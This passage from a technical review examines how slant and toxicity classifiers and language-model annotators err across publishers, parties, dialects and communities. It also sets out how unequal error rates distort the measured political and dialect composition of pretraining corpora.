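| BERT, publishers not seen in training | 36.8% |
| Always giving the most common label | 41.7% |

BERT did worse at classifying the political slant of articles from unfamiliar publishers than a program that gives every article the same label. In a separate experiment, BERT correctly identified which of 73 publishers an article came from four times in five.

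Baly and colleagues recovered part of the loss by changing the training. They trained the model on sets of three articles to treat two articles of the same leaning from different publishers as more alike than two of different leanings from the same publisher. This raised accuracy on unfamiliar publishers to 51.4 per cent. Publishers seldom print articles of different leanings, so each of the 35,017 sets had to include at least one of the 1,080 articles whose label differed from its publisher's. Adding the profiles of each publisher's Twitter followers raised accuracy to 72.0 per cent, but such a classifier classifies an article partly by who follows its publisher. It would also be no use for most web pages, because their sites have no such following.

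### Party cues in prompted models

Developers can also prompt a large language model to classify slant instead of training a classifier. Such a model isn't trained on publisher labels, but it has learned from pretraining which tastes go with which party. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to guess whether users of Debate.org and Reddit were Republicans or Democrats. On Debate.org, it did almost as well from arguments about religion (an F1 score of 0.74) as from arguments about politics (0.75), where guessing would score 0.5. On Reddit, it reached 0.80 from comments in non-political forums when the researchers combined its most confident guesses about each user. Words that raised its confidence included "Taylor Swift" and "Tesla".

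The model was right to use these cues, because Lee and colleagues had asked about the person's party. A slant classifier should ignore them, since a Republican's review of a Taylor Swift concert need not take a political position. The study shows that the model has learned these cues, and that a prompt asking whether a page "leans Democratic" may lead it to use them. It does not show whether a model can ignore the cues when the question is about the text.

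### How well classifiers do on unfamiliar text

Volf and Simko ran nine existing models on all 12 datasets, and each did much better on the kind of text it had been trained on. One model, trained on GPT-4's statements, had an F1 score of 99 out of 100 on those statements and 43 on news articles that AllSides had rated individually. It had only two labels, so guessing would have scored about 50. The best model with a centre label scored 68 on one set of news articles and 46 on Qbias, a set of news texts that average 66 words.

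The researchers then trained their own models on ten of the datasets, leaving out two that overlapped heavily with another. To measure performance on unfamiliar text, they trained a model on nine datasets and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each dataset. They trained their final models on all ten. The table compares F1 scores for the better of their two model designs.

| Test texts | Dataset left out of training | Dataset included in training |
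|---|---|---|
| Podcast descriptions | 91.2 | 99.8 |
| Politicians' tweets | 71.3 | 82.1 |
| News, rated by article | 64.3 | 89.0 |
| News from Common Crawl, rated by publisher | 45.9 | 88.9 |
| Qbias | 42.3 | 57.9 |
| Average of all ten | 66.2 | 87.2 |

The podcasts and tweets have no centre label, which makes them easier to classify. The final model's average of 87.2 is the best result anyone had reported on these datasets, but it applies to new texts from familiar sources. Someone auditing a pretraining corpus should expect a score closer to 66, because most of the web is unlike any of the ten datasets.

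Even 66 may be too high, because during training Volf and Simko chose the best version of each model by its score on a sample from the left-out dataset, so that dataset was not entirely unseen. Several of the news datasets also draw on publishers that AllSides rates, so a model could have been trained on a publisher's articles in one dataset and tested on articles from the same publisher in another. Volf and Simko warn that they haven't checked whether their final models learned publishers' styles.

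Ordinary people are harder to classify than politicians. Volf and Simko cite work by Cohen and Ruths in which classifiers were over 90 per cent accurate on tweets by politicians and politically vocal users, but barely 65 per cent accurate on tweets by everyone else.

### German parties and the positions they never discuss

*Ideology Prediction of German Political Texts* (Schneider, Steuber and colleagues, 2026) takes its labels from parties' reactions to what a text proposes. One source is the minutes of the Bundestag, which record which parties applauded or heckled a speech. The other is the Wahl-O-Mat, a government-run voting guide for which parties officially state whether they agree with proposals such as a wealth tax.

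Their classifier estimates, for each of six parties, the probability p that the party would agree with a text. Each party also has an angle θ, from −90° for Die Linke on the far left, through 0° for the economically liberal FDP, to 90° for the AfD on the far right. The text's score is

s = atan2(Σ p sin θ, Σ p cos θ) / 90°,

where the sums run over the six parties and atan2 gives the angle, in degrees, of the combined vector. The score runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A sentence calling for good day-care centres, all-day schools and flexible working scored −0.33, because the FDP, the Greens and the Social Democrats were the likeliest to agree with it.

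The formula works poorly for opinions that only the two outermost parties share. Schneider and colleagues note that Die Linke and the AfD may both oppose sending arms to a country under attack, one out of pacifism and the other out of nationalism. The two parties' vectors point in opposite directions and cancel out. If the classifier gave each of these parties a probability of 0.9 and each of the other four 0.1, the text would score −0.24, fairly close to the centre, even though every party near the centre would reject it.

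The researchers tested their models on 33 newspapers, comparing the average score of each one's political articles with readers' ratings of it. The best model was off by 0.19 on average, or 0.17 after they adjusted the angles to fit these same newspapers. Errors on single articles can cancel out in these averages. On tweets by members of parliament, accuracy was between 50 and 65 per cent for short tweets and above 80 per cent for tweets of at least 50 words.

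The classifier treats a quoted opinion as the author's own, which would matter in a web corpus. One tweet quoted a Social Democratic minister as saying that a human society must overcome male society, and the classifier would call the tweet left-wing whether its author was applauding or mocking her. Web pages that criticise an opponent often quote at length, so a conservative blog about left-wing politicians could count as left-wing.

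The classifier's other error is to misjudge ideas that parliament doesn't discuss. It scored the anarchist slogan "Property is theft" at 0.78, well to the right. Schneider and colleagues suggest that such statements are missing from parliamentary debates and the main parties' programmes, so the classifier had nothing to compare the slogan with. It also can't distinguish positions to the left of Die Linke from Die Linke's own, or positions to the right of the AfD from the AfD's. Communities with such positions may be small, but many write a great deal online.

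### Errors that differ by publisher and subject

Better training can raise a classifier's average score while making its errors more unequal. In *Beyond Ideological Similarity*, Chatterjee and Bauer (2026) further trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on about 339,000 news articles. They also trained some versions to predict an article's themes, its tone (how positive or negative it is), or both. They then fine-tuned each version on several political tasks. None of the added prediction tasks helped on every political task.

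One task was to find sentences with politically biased wording in news stories. The table gives the share of these sentences the classifier missed.

| | New York Times | Fox News |
|---|---|---|
| Without themes and tone | 52.7% | 51.6% |
| With themes and tone | 36.9% | 45.4% |

The addition reduced the misses for both publishers, but it widened the gap between them from 1 point to 8.5. A researcher who used the improved classifier to compare the two would miss more of the biased wording at Fox News, so Fox would look more neutral by comparison than it is. The exact figures are uncertain because Chatterjee and Bauer pretrained each version only once, and the gain in the overall score for this task could have been due to chance.

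Another task was to classify tweets on 12 subjects as left, centre or right. When the training data covered a tweet's subject, the version without themes and tone put 33 per cent of the left- and right-leaning tweets on the opposite side. When it didn't, the figure was 61 per cent, and the versions with themes or tone did no better. Guessing randomly between left and right would get 50 per cent wrong. The model may have learned associations that reverse between subjects, since calls for stricter government control tend to come from the left on business and from the right on immigration. Larger models would probably do better than RoBERTa, but these results suggest that a classifier trained on a few well-known controversies may be unreliable across the whole web.

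### Measuring the slant of pretraining corpora

Ceron and colleagues made the main attempt to measure slant in pretraining data, by prompting two recent large models. They drew 500,000 random documents from Dolma 3 and 200,000 from each of three other corpora, leaving out collections of code and mathematics. They then removed documents that the fastText language identifier scored at 0.7 or less for English. Lucy and colleagues found that fastText gives lower scores to pages from Asia, so this step may have removed some English text by Asian writers before the models assessed its slant.

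Two models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B, each labelled every document left, neutral or right. If one model labelled a document neutral and the other labelled it left or right, the document got the left or right label. If one labelled it left and the other right, it got Gemma's label. This rule finds more political documents than either model alone. Each model found only about half of the left-leaning news articles, and together they found 59 per cent.

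| Corpus | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolmino 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 (1.59–1.73) |
| Dolma 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 (1.73–1.82) |
| RefinedWeb | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 (2.17–2.38) |
| The Pile | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 (2.45–2.66) |

Olmo 3 trained on Dolma 3 and then on Dolmino 3, a smaller, more heavily filtered corpus. The intervals account only for sampling error. They would be just as narrow if the classifier mislabeled one document in ten.

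Ceron and colleagues also used a separate classifier to record whether documents supported or opposed eight policies. The balance of opinion in the training data correlated strongly with the opinions in the output of models trained on it (r = 0.88 on average), although this doesn't show that one caused the other.

### How far the validation goes

The researchers checked the slant classifier against two sets of human labels. The first covered 2,923 articles from the most-visited American news sites of 2019. For the second, they chose 200 documents from Dolma that were close in meaning to statements about the eight policies. Two people recorded each document's position on every policy, and the researchers converted these positions into 81 left and 64 right labels. The table shows the share of each group that the classifier labelled correctly.

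| | News articles | Dolma documents |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 59% | 81% |
| Neutral | 86% | not tested |
| Right | 75% | 89% |

In both sets, the classifier missed more of the left-leaning texts than of the right-leaning ones. The 16-point gap on news has a margin of error of about 4 points, so it is real for articles of this kind. The 8-point gap on the Dolma documents has a margin of about 11 points and could be chance. An auditor could use these error rates to recalculate the left-to-right ratio, as a later section does, but the result will depend on which set of texts resembles the corpus.

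The news results also slightly overstate the classifier's accuracy, because the researchers used these same articles to choose among 14 prompts and several models. The error rates don't apply to the web as a whole either. The classifier gave a left or right label to 14 per cent of the neutral news articles but to only 6 per cent of all the documents in Dolma 3, so it must make this mistake less often on ordinary web pages. How much less often is unknown, because the Dolma test had no neutral documents. This matters because about 94 per cent of the corpus got the neutral label, so even a small error rate on neutral pages could produce a large part of the left and right totals.

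The researchers sorted 30,000 documents labelled neutral, drawn from six datasets, by vocabulary to see what the label covered. Most were not political, but one group of 658 documents, about 2 per cent, dealt with government and elections. That share is about as large as the right-leaning share of Dolma 3, so if many of those documents take a side, the ratio could shift noticeably.

Ceron and colleagues also counted documents from 94 news sites whose leaning they knew from the labelled articles. In Dolma 3, documents from left-leaning sites outnumbered those from right-leaning sites by about 5.5 to 1. The classifier also found a left slant, but its ratio was a third as large. The choice of sites helps explain the difference, since 74 of the 94 count as left-leaning. A site also counts as left-leaning if it has more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones, even if most of its articles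 are neutral.

### Communities that remain untested

The prompt in this study defines left as Democratic or progressive and right as Republican or conservative, and lists American phrases as clues. It treats "death tax" as a sign of the right and "estate tax" as a sign of the left, although "estate tax" is also the tax's legal name. But the corpora cover the politics of many countries. In RefinedWeb and The Pile, one of the 20 most common topics among both left- and right-leaning documents concerned Narendra Modi and the Bharatiya Janata Party, which governs India. The classifier had to fit these documents into the American party system, and all the news articles used to check it came from sites popular in the United States. The 12 datasets that Volf and Simko collected are also American, and Schneider and colleagues warn against using a classifier in a country with a different political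 culture.

Religious movements are a second gap. In three of the four corpora, a topic with words such as "Jesus", "church" and "Bible" was among the 20 most common in right-leaning documents but not in left-leaning ones. Conservative writers may discuss their faith more, or the classifier may treat religious language as a sign of the right. If the latter is true, it would mislabel a sermon that calls for higher welfare spending. The Dolma test can't settle this, because the researchers kept only documents whose positions all fell on the same side. They would have excluded a Catholic writer's article that supported generous welfare and opposed abortion.

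Regional movements also fit the left-right scale poorly. Supporters of independence for Scotland or Catalonia include people on both the left and the right, and none of these studies tested whether a classifier can distinguish between the two groups.

One small study has tested how language models classify political writing in dialect. In *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025) had five older models decide whether tweets were for or against Joe Biden, Bernie Sanders or Donald Trump. They compared 339 tweets labelled as AAL with an equal number in standard American English. The abstract reports that models associate AAL with opposition to Trump, but in the results only one model does, and only slightly. The rate at which a model recognised a given stance differed between the dialects by 4 to 9 percentage points on average, depending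 on the model. If the AAL tweets divide evenly between the three politicians and the two stances, each comparison uses about 56 of them, and chance alone would produce gaps averaging about 4 points.

Text complexity mattered more than dialect, with average gaps of 7 to 20 points between simpler and more complex texts. Mistral was up to 40 points less likely to recognise opposition to marijuana in the simplest texts than in others, though each level of complexity had only 262 texts across four topics. The models may therefore make larger errors on writing with short words and sentences than on writing in AAL.

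The dialect result still offers little reassurance. Dubreuil and colleagues took their AAL labels from the classifier that Blodgett and colleagues built, and any mislabelled tweets would have made the gap look smaller. Every tweet was also about one of three famous politicians, so the test didn't measure how a slant classifier would handle an argument in AAL about rents or policing that names no politician.

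## Human and model annotators as the source of reference labels

Researchers measure a classifier's errors by comparing its output with annotators' labels. If the annotators misread a dialect or a political position, a classifier that makes the same mistake counts as correct.

In this invented example, annotators label 1,000 posts in African American Language (AAL) as toxic or harmless. The people who wrote and received the posts would call 100 of them toxic. The annotators label those 100 correctly but also label 180 harmless posts toxic, because they mistake some everyday AAL expressions for insults. The table compares a classifier that copies these errors with one that makes none.

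| | Copies the annotators | Makes no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Posts flagged | 280 | 100 |
| Accuracy, by the annotators' labels | 100% | 82% |
| True positive rate, by the annotators' labels | 100% | 36% |
| Actual false positive rate | 20% | 0% |

A developer who trusted the annotators would choose the worse classifier. Random annotator errors do less harm because they have no pattern a classifier could learn. They make every classifier look somewhat worse than it is.

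### Annotators' attitudes and their reading of AAL

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, tested whether people's beliefs affect how they label toxic language. In their first experiment, 641 Americans rated how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts were in AAL, five contained swearing and five were hostile to Black people, with no overlap between the three sets. The participants also answered questions about their politics and attitudes.

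Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist (r = −0.57) and the AAL posts as slightly more racist (r = 0.09). Racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in ratings of the anti-Black posts and less than 1 per cent for the AAL posts. No attitude was significantly related to how offensive participants found the AAL posts, and Black and white participants' ratings did not differ significantly.

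The second experiment imitated ordinary dataset building by having 173 people rate 571 posts, with six ratings per post. This time conservatives rated the AAL posts as more offensive and more racist. However, these posts could also contain swear words and slurs. Conservatives had rated swearing as more offensive in the first experiment (r = 0.17), so some of their apparent reaction to AAL may be a reaction to swearing.

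Sap and colleagues also compared the annotators' ratings with scores from Perspective, the toxicity tool. On AAL posts, Perspective's scores correlated better with the racism ratings of annotators who believe there is one correct way to use English than with those of other annotators (a difference in r of 0.14). Perspective would therefore look more accurate to a developer whose annotators held that belief.

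Other studies also suggest that an annotator's race poorly predicts the labels they give. In *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026), white annotators gave comments about people of colour an average hate-speech score of 0.07 and other annotators gave 0.03, a tiny gap on a scale with a standard deviation of 2.3. Similar averages can still hide disagreement about individual comments. Ideology had a clearer effect in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about American elections, where annotators further to the right were somewhat more likely to label a post hate speech (ρ ≈ 0.14). This suggests that conservatives don't always label fewer posts as hate speech, and the direction of the effect probably depends on whom a post attacks.

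Some annotators don't understand the text. One annotator in *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) rated their confidence at 2 out of 5 because they found much of the AAL hard to follow.

Annotators from the community can read tweets differently from outsiders. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, community members found more of every emotion except disgust, which outsiders saw more often in tweets with many AAL features. The study used only the community members' labels as its reference, so its false positive rates for emotion classifiers would have been different with the outsiders' labels.

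### Disagreement among AAL speakers

Hiring annotators from the community does not guarantee a single answer. The three AAL speakers who read web pages for *Data Caricatures* agreed well on some questions and not at all on others. The study measured agreement with kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of texts on which annotators agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

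| Question | κ |
|---|---|
| Does the text have AAL features? | 0.747 |
| Did a native AAL speaker write it? | 0.619 |
| Is it appropriate for a language model to generate? | 0.188 |
| Does it reinforce stereotypes? | −0.021 |

Two people who each answer "yes" for a quarter of the texts would agree on 62.5 per cent of them by chance. A kappa of −0.021 means agreeing slightly less often than that. This kappa was calculated from fewer texts than the first one in the table, but ignorance of AAL can't explain the disagreement, since all three annotators were native speakers. They could recognise a native speaker's writing but disagreed about which portrayals do harm. If a developer tested a stereotype filter against one annotator's labels, its measured error rate could be very different from the rate against another annotator's labels.

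### Party names and political labels

Political labels depend on what annotators know about the source. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, had ten coders label 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos as positive, negative or neutral towards it. They removed the real party names and randomly attributed each statement to one of four parties or to none. One coder might read "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" while another read the same sentence beginning "We Greens".

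Attributing a statement to the Greens raised the probability of a positive label by 22 percentage points. Attributing it to the far-right Freedom Party made a negative label more likely, and the names of the two centrist parties had no effect. (The abstract gives the opposite direction for the Freedom Party result, but the study's regression coefficients clearly support the direction given here.) Coders seemed to rely on the party name mainly when a statement was ambiguous.

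Whether this is an error depends on what the label is for. "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants" could be friendly or hostile, and knowing the party helps a reader guess which. But if an auditor wants to measure the slant of the wording itself, labels that depend on the party name partly measure who published the text. A slant classifier that has learned to recognise publishers would then agree with the human labels because both reflect the publisher.

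### Language models as annotators

Developers increasingly get labels from language models, which may show these biases too. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) repeated the Austrian experiment with four models of the time, two from OpenAI and two from Meta. Each model labelled all 200 statements under all five attributions. The models' labels shifted in the same directions as the human coders' had, and the names of the centrist parties also affected them.

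In the same kind of regression that gave 22 points for humans, the Greens' name raised the models' probability of labeling a typical statement positive by 45.6 points. The average rise across all statements was only 13.9 points, presumably because many statements are too clear for a party name to change the label.

The published version, *LLMs as annotators* (2025), also reports that telling the models to disregard the party did not remove the effect. However, it found no systematic difference between the parties on 200 statements about less divisive subjects. The models may therefore use party names mainly where the parties have well-known positions.

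Names still influence later models, at least when the models are asked for opinions. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b simulated Spanish voters reading identical posts attributed to different politicians. A rival's name lowered the simulated voters' support, while the name of a politician from their own side rarely raised it. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a model's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85 per cent to 0 when the prompt attributed the statement to a person from China. Agreeing with a text is a different task from labelling it, but the same associations could affect both.

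Language models' ratings also vary with dialect. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models. All 19 rated AAL texts as less professional in tone than standard American English texts and rated their writers as less educated, and 18 rated the AAL texts as more toxic. The average gap in toxicity (0.09) was about an eighth of the gap in professional tone (0.77). Quality filters such as FineWeb-Edu's learn from a language model's grades, and a model that rates AAL as unprofessional may also give it low marks for style, though the study did not test grades for educational value.

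### An audit of three small models

*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) tested whether models avoid labels that seem socially undesirable. Three open 7-billion-parameter models labelled tweets for six tasks, including hate speech and opinions on abortion. The table compares their results under a plain prompt with the published human labels.

| | Hateful tweets missed | Other tweets flagged as hateful | Estimated share of hateful tweets | Estimated share opposing abortion |
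|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | | | 43.0% | 67.5% |
| Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 43.0% | 27.9% |
| Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 75.2% | 43.9% |
| Qwen | 6.5% | 53.3% | 70.6% | 43.9% |

Zephyr's estimate of the share of hateful tweets in the sample is exactly right only because its errors cancel out. The hateful tweets it misses make up 13.6 per cent of the sample, and it wrongly flags the same number of other tweets. With the same error rates on a corpus where 10 per cent of tweets were hateful, its estimate would be 28 per cent. Its errors were more lopsided on a related task, where it missed 72.9 per cent of offensive tweets and wrongly flagged 3.1 per cent of the rest.

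All three models labelled too many tweets about abortion neutral. An auditor using any of them would underestimate opposition to abortion by 24 to 40 percentage points relative to the human labels. Changing the prompt did not reliably help. Asking Mistral to reason first raised its estimate of opposition from 43.9 to 53.9 per cent, but a prompt that stressed safety and fairness lowered it to 37.1 per cent.

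These models are small and old, the abortion task had only 280 tweets, and Kotte doesn't claim that the pattern holds for other political subjects. The audit also treats the human labels as correct. The Austrian coders were quick to read a position into ambiguous statements, so some of the gap could come from human annotators seeing opposition in vague tweets.

Using a stronger model doesn't settle which labels are right. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) had eight models decide whether Russian news reports attributed events to the country's officials. The models disagreed so much that a researcher could reach opposite conclusions depending on which model they used. In *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026), models without fine-tuning exaggerated how much an article's tone towards a topic affects its perceived ideology. Fine-tuning on human labels reduced the exaggeration, but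 it would also teach a model any misreading the human annotators shared.

### A null result on annotators' demographics

Some evidence suggests that models match different groups of annotators about equally well. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, had gpt-oss-120b label three datasets for irony, sarcasm and hate speech about Brexit. They took 1,000 human ratings from each dataset and compared the model's error rates across groups of annotators, such as those defined by age or ethnicity.

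None of the differences was significant after they corrected for 21 tests. Testing so many differences will produce some low p-values by chance, so they required a p-value below about 0.002, and the lowest was 0.031. (Their table lists 24 tests, which would make the threshold slightly stricter and the result the same.)

The samples were too small to rule out sizeable gaps. With one prompt, the model disagreed with 38 per cent of the sarcasm ratings by Black annotators and with 23 to 30 per cent of those by other ethnic groups, but only 117 ratings came from Black annotators. The same paper did find large differences in its main experiments, where GPT-5.2's estimates of how offensive people would find Reddit comments were off by 24 to 28 percentage points for people aged 50 and over and by 8 to 14 points for those under 35.

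A model can also have equal error rates against two groups' labels but err in opposite directions. In the Brexit data, one group of annotators labelled 5 per cent of the tweets hateful and the other labelled 21 per cent, so a model that labelled 13 per cent hateful would flag too many by the first group's standard and too few by the second's.

Mehrotra and colleagues compared groups of annotators, while the errors in filters and slant classifiers depend on who wrote the text. A model could agree with Black and white annotators equally often and still misread AAL more than other English, because both groups could notice the same mistakes. Their null result therefore doesn't contradict the findings on dialect.

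### Whose reading should count

Researchers who use only annotators from the writer's community assume that its members understand the text best. That is reasonable for judging what an AAL expression means, but less so for judging political slant, because people may see their own side's views as neutral.

A cheaper option is to change the information outsiders get about a text. Telling crowdworkers that a tweet was probably in AAL made them less likely to call it offensive. This approach assumes that context improves annotators' reading, while hiding party names assumes that context distorts it. Both assumptions can be right, because knowing the dialect helps annotators understand the words, but seeing a party's name can lead them to label the text by party instead of by what it says.

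Collecting several labels per document and taking the majority or the average assumes that disagreement is mostly noise. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, show what this can achieve when annotators estimate how a group would judge a text. The expected squared error of the average of *k* annotators is

μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k,

where μ is the annotators' average bias, V is the variance of their individual errors and γ is the correlation between those errors. Adding annotators shrinks only the last term, so a shared misreading remains however many people label the text. Majority votes can also silence a small community. If 13 per cent of annotators belong to it and five random annotators label each document, its members form a majority on fewer than 2 per cent of documents.

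Amin and colleagues also found that a language model can estimate a group's average judgement well. For women's views on whether comments were toxic, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels. The test covered only women, men and non-binary people, and the researchers expect models to do worse on small or rarely represented groups. The test also measured accuracy against the group's average opinion, which is a poor standard if its members disagree as much as the three AAL speakers did about stereotypes.

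Reporting results separately for each community of annotators avoids deciding who is right, but it depends on the auditor choosing meaningful communities. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) argues that political judgements depend on political and social identity together, so separating annotators by race alone would miss some of the disagreement. Finer groups need more annotators. An auditor can report that 5 per cent of the Brexit tweets are hateful by one group's labels and 21 per cent by the other's, but a developer filtering the same tweets still has to choose a standard for deciding which to keep.

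## How unequal error rates distort a corpus's measured composition

Once an auditor has chosen reference labels, the classifier's error rates determine how far its counts are from the true shares. If the rates are the same in every community, differences between communities look smaller than they are. If the rates differ, the counts can show a false difference, or hide or reverse a real one.

### The measured share of a group

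The measured share is the share of a group's documents that the classifier flags. It includes documents that have the property and documents that don't, so

m = t × π + f × (1 − π),

where m is the measured share, π is the prevalence, t is the true positive rate and f is the false positive rate. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive the same formula for medical tests.

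A classifier with a true positive rate of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent measures a category's share of the corpus correctly when the true share is 20 per cent, because its errors cancel. If the true share is only 5 per cent, the same classifier flags 8.75 per cent of documents, 4 per cent correctly and 4.75 per cent wrongly. The measured share is then 75 per cent too high, although the classifier labels 94 per cent of documents correctly. Meertens, Diks and colleagues (2020) warn statistical agencies about this problem in *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* and trace it to a 1954 paper.

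When a property is rare, the false positive rate matters most in estimating its prevalence. In a Covid-19 survey in Santa Clara County, California, 50 people tested positive for antibodies. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) reports that the estimated prevalence hardly depended on whether the test's true positive rate was 80 or 95 per cent, but rose by about 1.3 percentage points when the false positive rate was lowered by 1 point. A high enough false positive rate made even a prevalence of zero plausible. Left- and right-leaning documents are also rare in pretraining corpora, so estimates of their prevalence are similarly sensitive to a classifier's false positive rate.

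### Equal error rates shrink contrasts

If a classifier has the same error rates in two groups, subtracting one measured share from the other gives

m₁ − m₂ = (t − f) × (π₁ − π₂).

If a classifier has the same true positive rate, t, and false positive rate, f, on two sources, the measured difference between them is the true difference multiplied by t − f, which is less than 1 for any imperfect classifier. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) gives the example of a value that 14 per cent of sentences in party manifestos express, but 6 per cent of sentences in news. A classifier with a true positive rate of 50 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent flags 11.3 per cent of the manifesto sentences and 7.7 per cent of the news sentences. The difference falls from 8 percentage points to 3.6, although the average of the two measured shares (9.5 per cent)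 is close to the true average of 10 per cent.

The measured difference between manifestos and news is smaller than the true difference because the classifier can miss a value only where it is present and wrongly flag it only where it is absent. Manifestos express the value more often, so they offer more chances for misses, while news offers more chances for false flags. Labelling more sentences with the same classifier would not correct this.

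Equal error rates preserve the direction of a contrast as long as t is larger than f, but errors that differ systematically can bias a result in any direction. In *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) therefore call it a widespread misconception that classifier errors can only make findings more cautious.

### Two communities with different false positive rates

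Suppose community A writes 90 per cent of a corpus and community B writes 10 per cent. Five per cent of each community's documents argue for a political side, and the classifier correctly flags 80 per cent of these. It wrongly flags 2 per cent of A's other documents but 12 per cent of B's, perhaps because it mistakes some of B's everyday expressions for slogans. The table shows the result for 100,000 documents.

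| | Community A | Community B | Whole corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Argue for a side | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 3,600 | 400 | 4,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 1,710 | 1,140 | 2,850 |
| True prevalence | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Measured share | 5.9% | 15.4% | 6.85% |

An auditor would conclude that B is 2.6 times as partisan as A, when they are equally partisan. B would also appear to contain 22 per cent of the partisan documents instead of 10. Yet the classifier labels 96 per cent of the corpus correctly, and the measured share of A's documents that are partisan is close to the truth. A later section shows how to correct these figures.

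With different error rates, the measured contrast has three parts:

m_B − m_A = (t_A − f_A)(π_B − π_A) + π_B(t_B − t_A) + (1 − π_B)(f_B − f_A).

The first part is the true contrast, shrunk as before. The second comes from the gap in true positive rates and the third from the gap in false positive rates. In the example, the first two are zero and the third is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 points. If the true positive rates had differed by 10 points instead, the measured contrast would have been only 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points. For a rare property, a gap in false positive rates therefore distorts the measured contrast far more than an equal gap in true positive rates.

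The next table keeps the classifier's error rates the same and changes how partisan the communities really are.

| True prevalence in A | True prevalence in B | Measured share in A | Measured share in B | Effect on the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5.9% | 15.4% | Created |
| 5% | 10% | 5.9% | 18.8% | Inflated |
| 10% | 5% | 9.8% | 15.4% | Reversed |
| 17.2% | 5% | 15.4% | 15.4% | Hidden |
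| 25% | 5% | 21.5% | 15.4% | Shrunk |

A would have to be more than three times as partisan as B before the classifier ranked it higher.

### Examples from labelled text

TeBlunthuis and colleagues found an effect of this kind in 448,000 comments from news sites, which people had labelled for toxicity and for disclosure of personal details such as race or ethnicity. The toxicity tool Perspective was 92 per cent accurate, but it wrongly flagged comments that disclosed a racial or ethnic identity more often than others. After controlling for identity, comments with more likes were slightly less toxic according to Perspective's labels, but likes and toxicity had no detectable relationship when the human labels were used. They also reviewed 48 studies that had used text classifiers, and only one had corrected for such errors.

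Yeste and Rosso measured unequal error rates using expert labels for 14,569 sentences. Their classifier wrongly flagged 8.1 per cent of manifesto sentences as expressing concern for others, compared with 2.8 per cent of news sentences. It also found more of the true cases in manifestos (55 per cent, against 41 per cent). Manifestos do express this value more often, so the unequal error rates enlarged a measured contrast that equal rates would have shrunk. Across all 19 values, the enlargement and shrinkage roughly cancelled, leaving the measured contrasts between manifestos and news at about the right size. Yeste and Rosso warn that the two effects may not cancel in another corpus.

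They also found that Gemma-2-9B, a small language model, reversed the order of the two genres when labelling the value of excitement and novelty. By the expert labels, this value appears in 6.9 per cent of manifesto sentences and 2.1 per cent of news sentences, but by Gemma's labels the figures were 1.7 and 4.9 per cent. If Gemma's error rates had been the same in both genres, its false positive rate would have been about 67 points above its true positive rate, and it would have flagged most of the sentences. It flagged less than 5 per cent in each genre, so its error rates must have differed between them.

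Wrong conclusions about groups are common even with larger models. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, used 18 language models to label text for 37 tasks from published social science, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the labels. One was whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. The best models' labels led to a different conclusion from the human labels for about 31 per cent of hypotheses. Missed differences were more common than false ones, as expected from shrinkage. But a researcher could have made 68 per cent of the real differences appear reversed by choosing a particular model and prompt from those tested.

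### Filters change the corpus before anyone measures it

A classifier's errors distort a measurement without changing the corpus. A filter changes the corpus itself. If communities A and B make up shares c_A and c_B of the raw text, and the filter keeps shares k_A and k_B of their documents, B's share afterwards is

c_B k_B / (c_A k_A + c_B k_B).

Dodge and colleagues report that C4's blocklist removed 42 per cent of documents labelled African American Language (AAL). Of the documents that remained, 0.07 per cent were labelled AAL and 97.8 per cent white-aligned English. Applying the formula in reverse with all four dialect categories gives an AAL share of 0.11 per cent before the blocklist, so the blocklist reduced AAL's measured share by nearly two-fifths. All these shares come from a dialect classifier that often mislabels web pages.

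A filter can also change prevalence within a community. If it keeps a share k₁ of the documents that have the property and k₀ of those that don't, the odds π / (1 − π) are multiplied by k₁ / k₀. Suppose a toxicity filter keeps 40 per cent of B's partisan documents and 60 per cent of its others. B's true prevalence then falls from 5 to 3.4 per cent. An auditor needs the two retention rates separately to calculate this change, because B's overall retention rate isn't enough to determine them.

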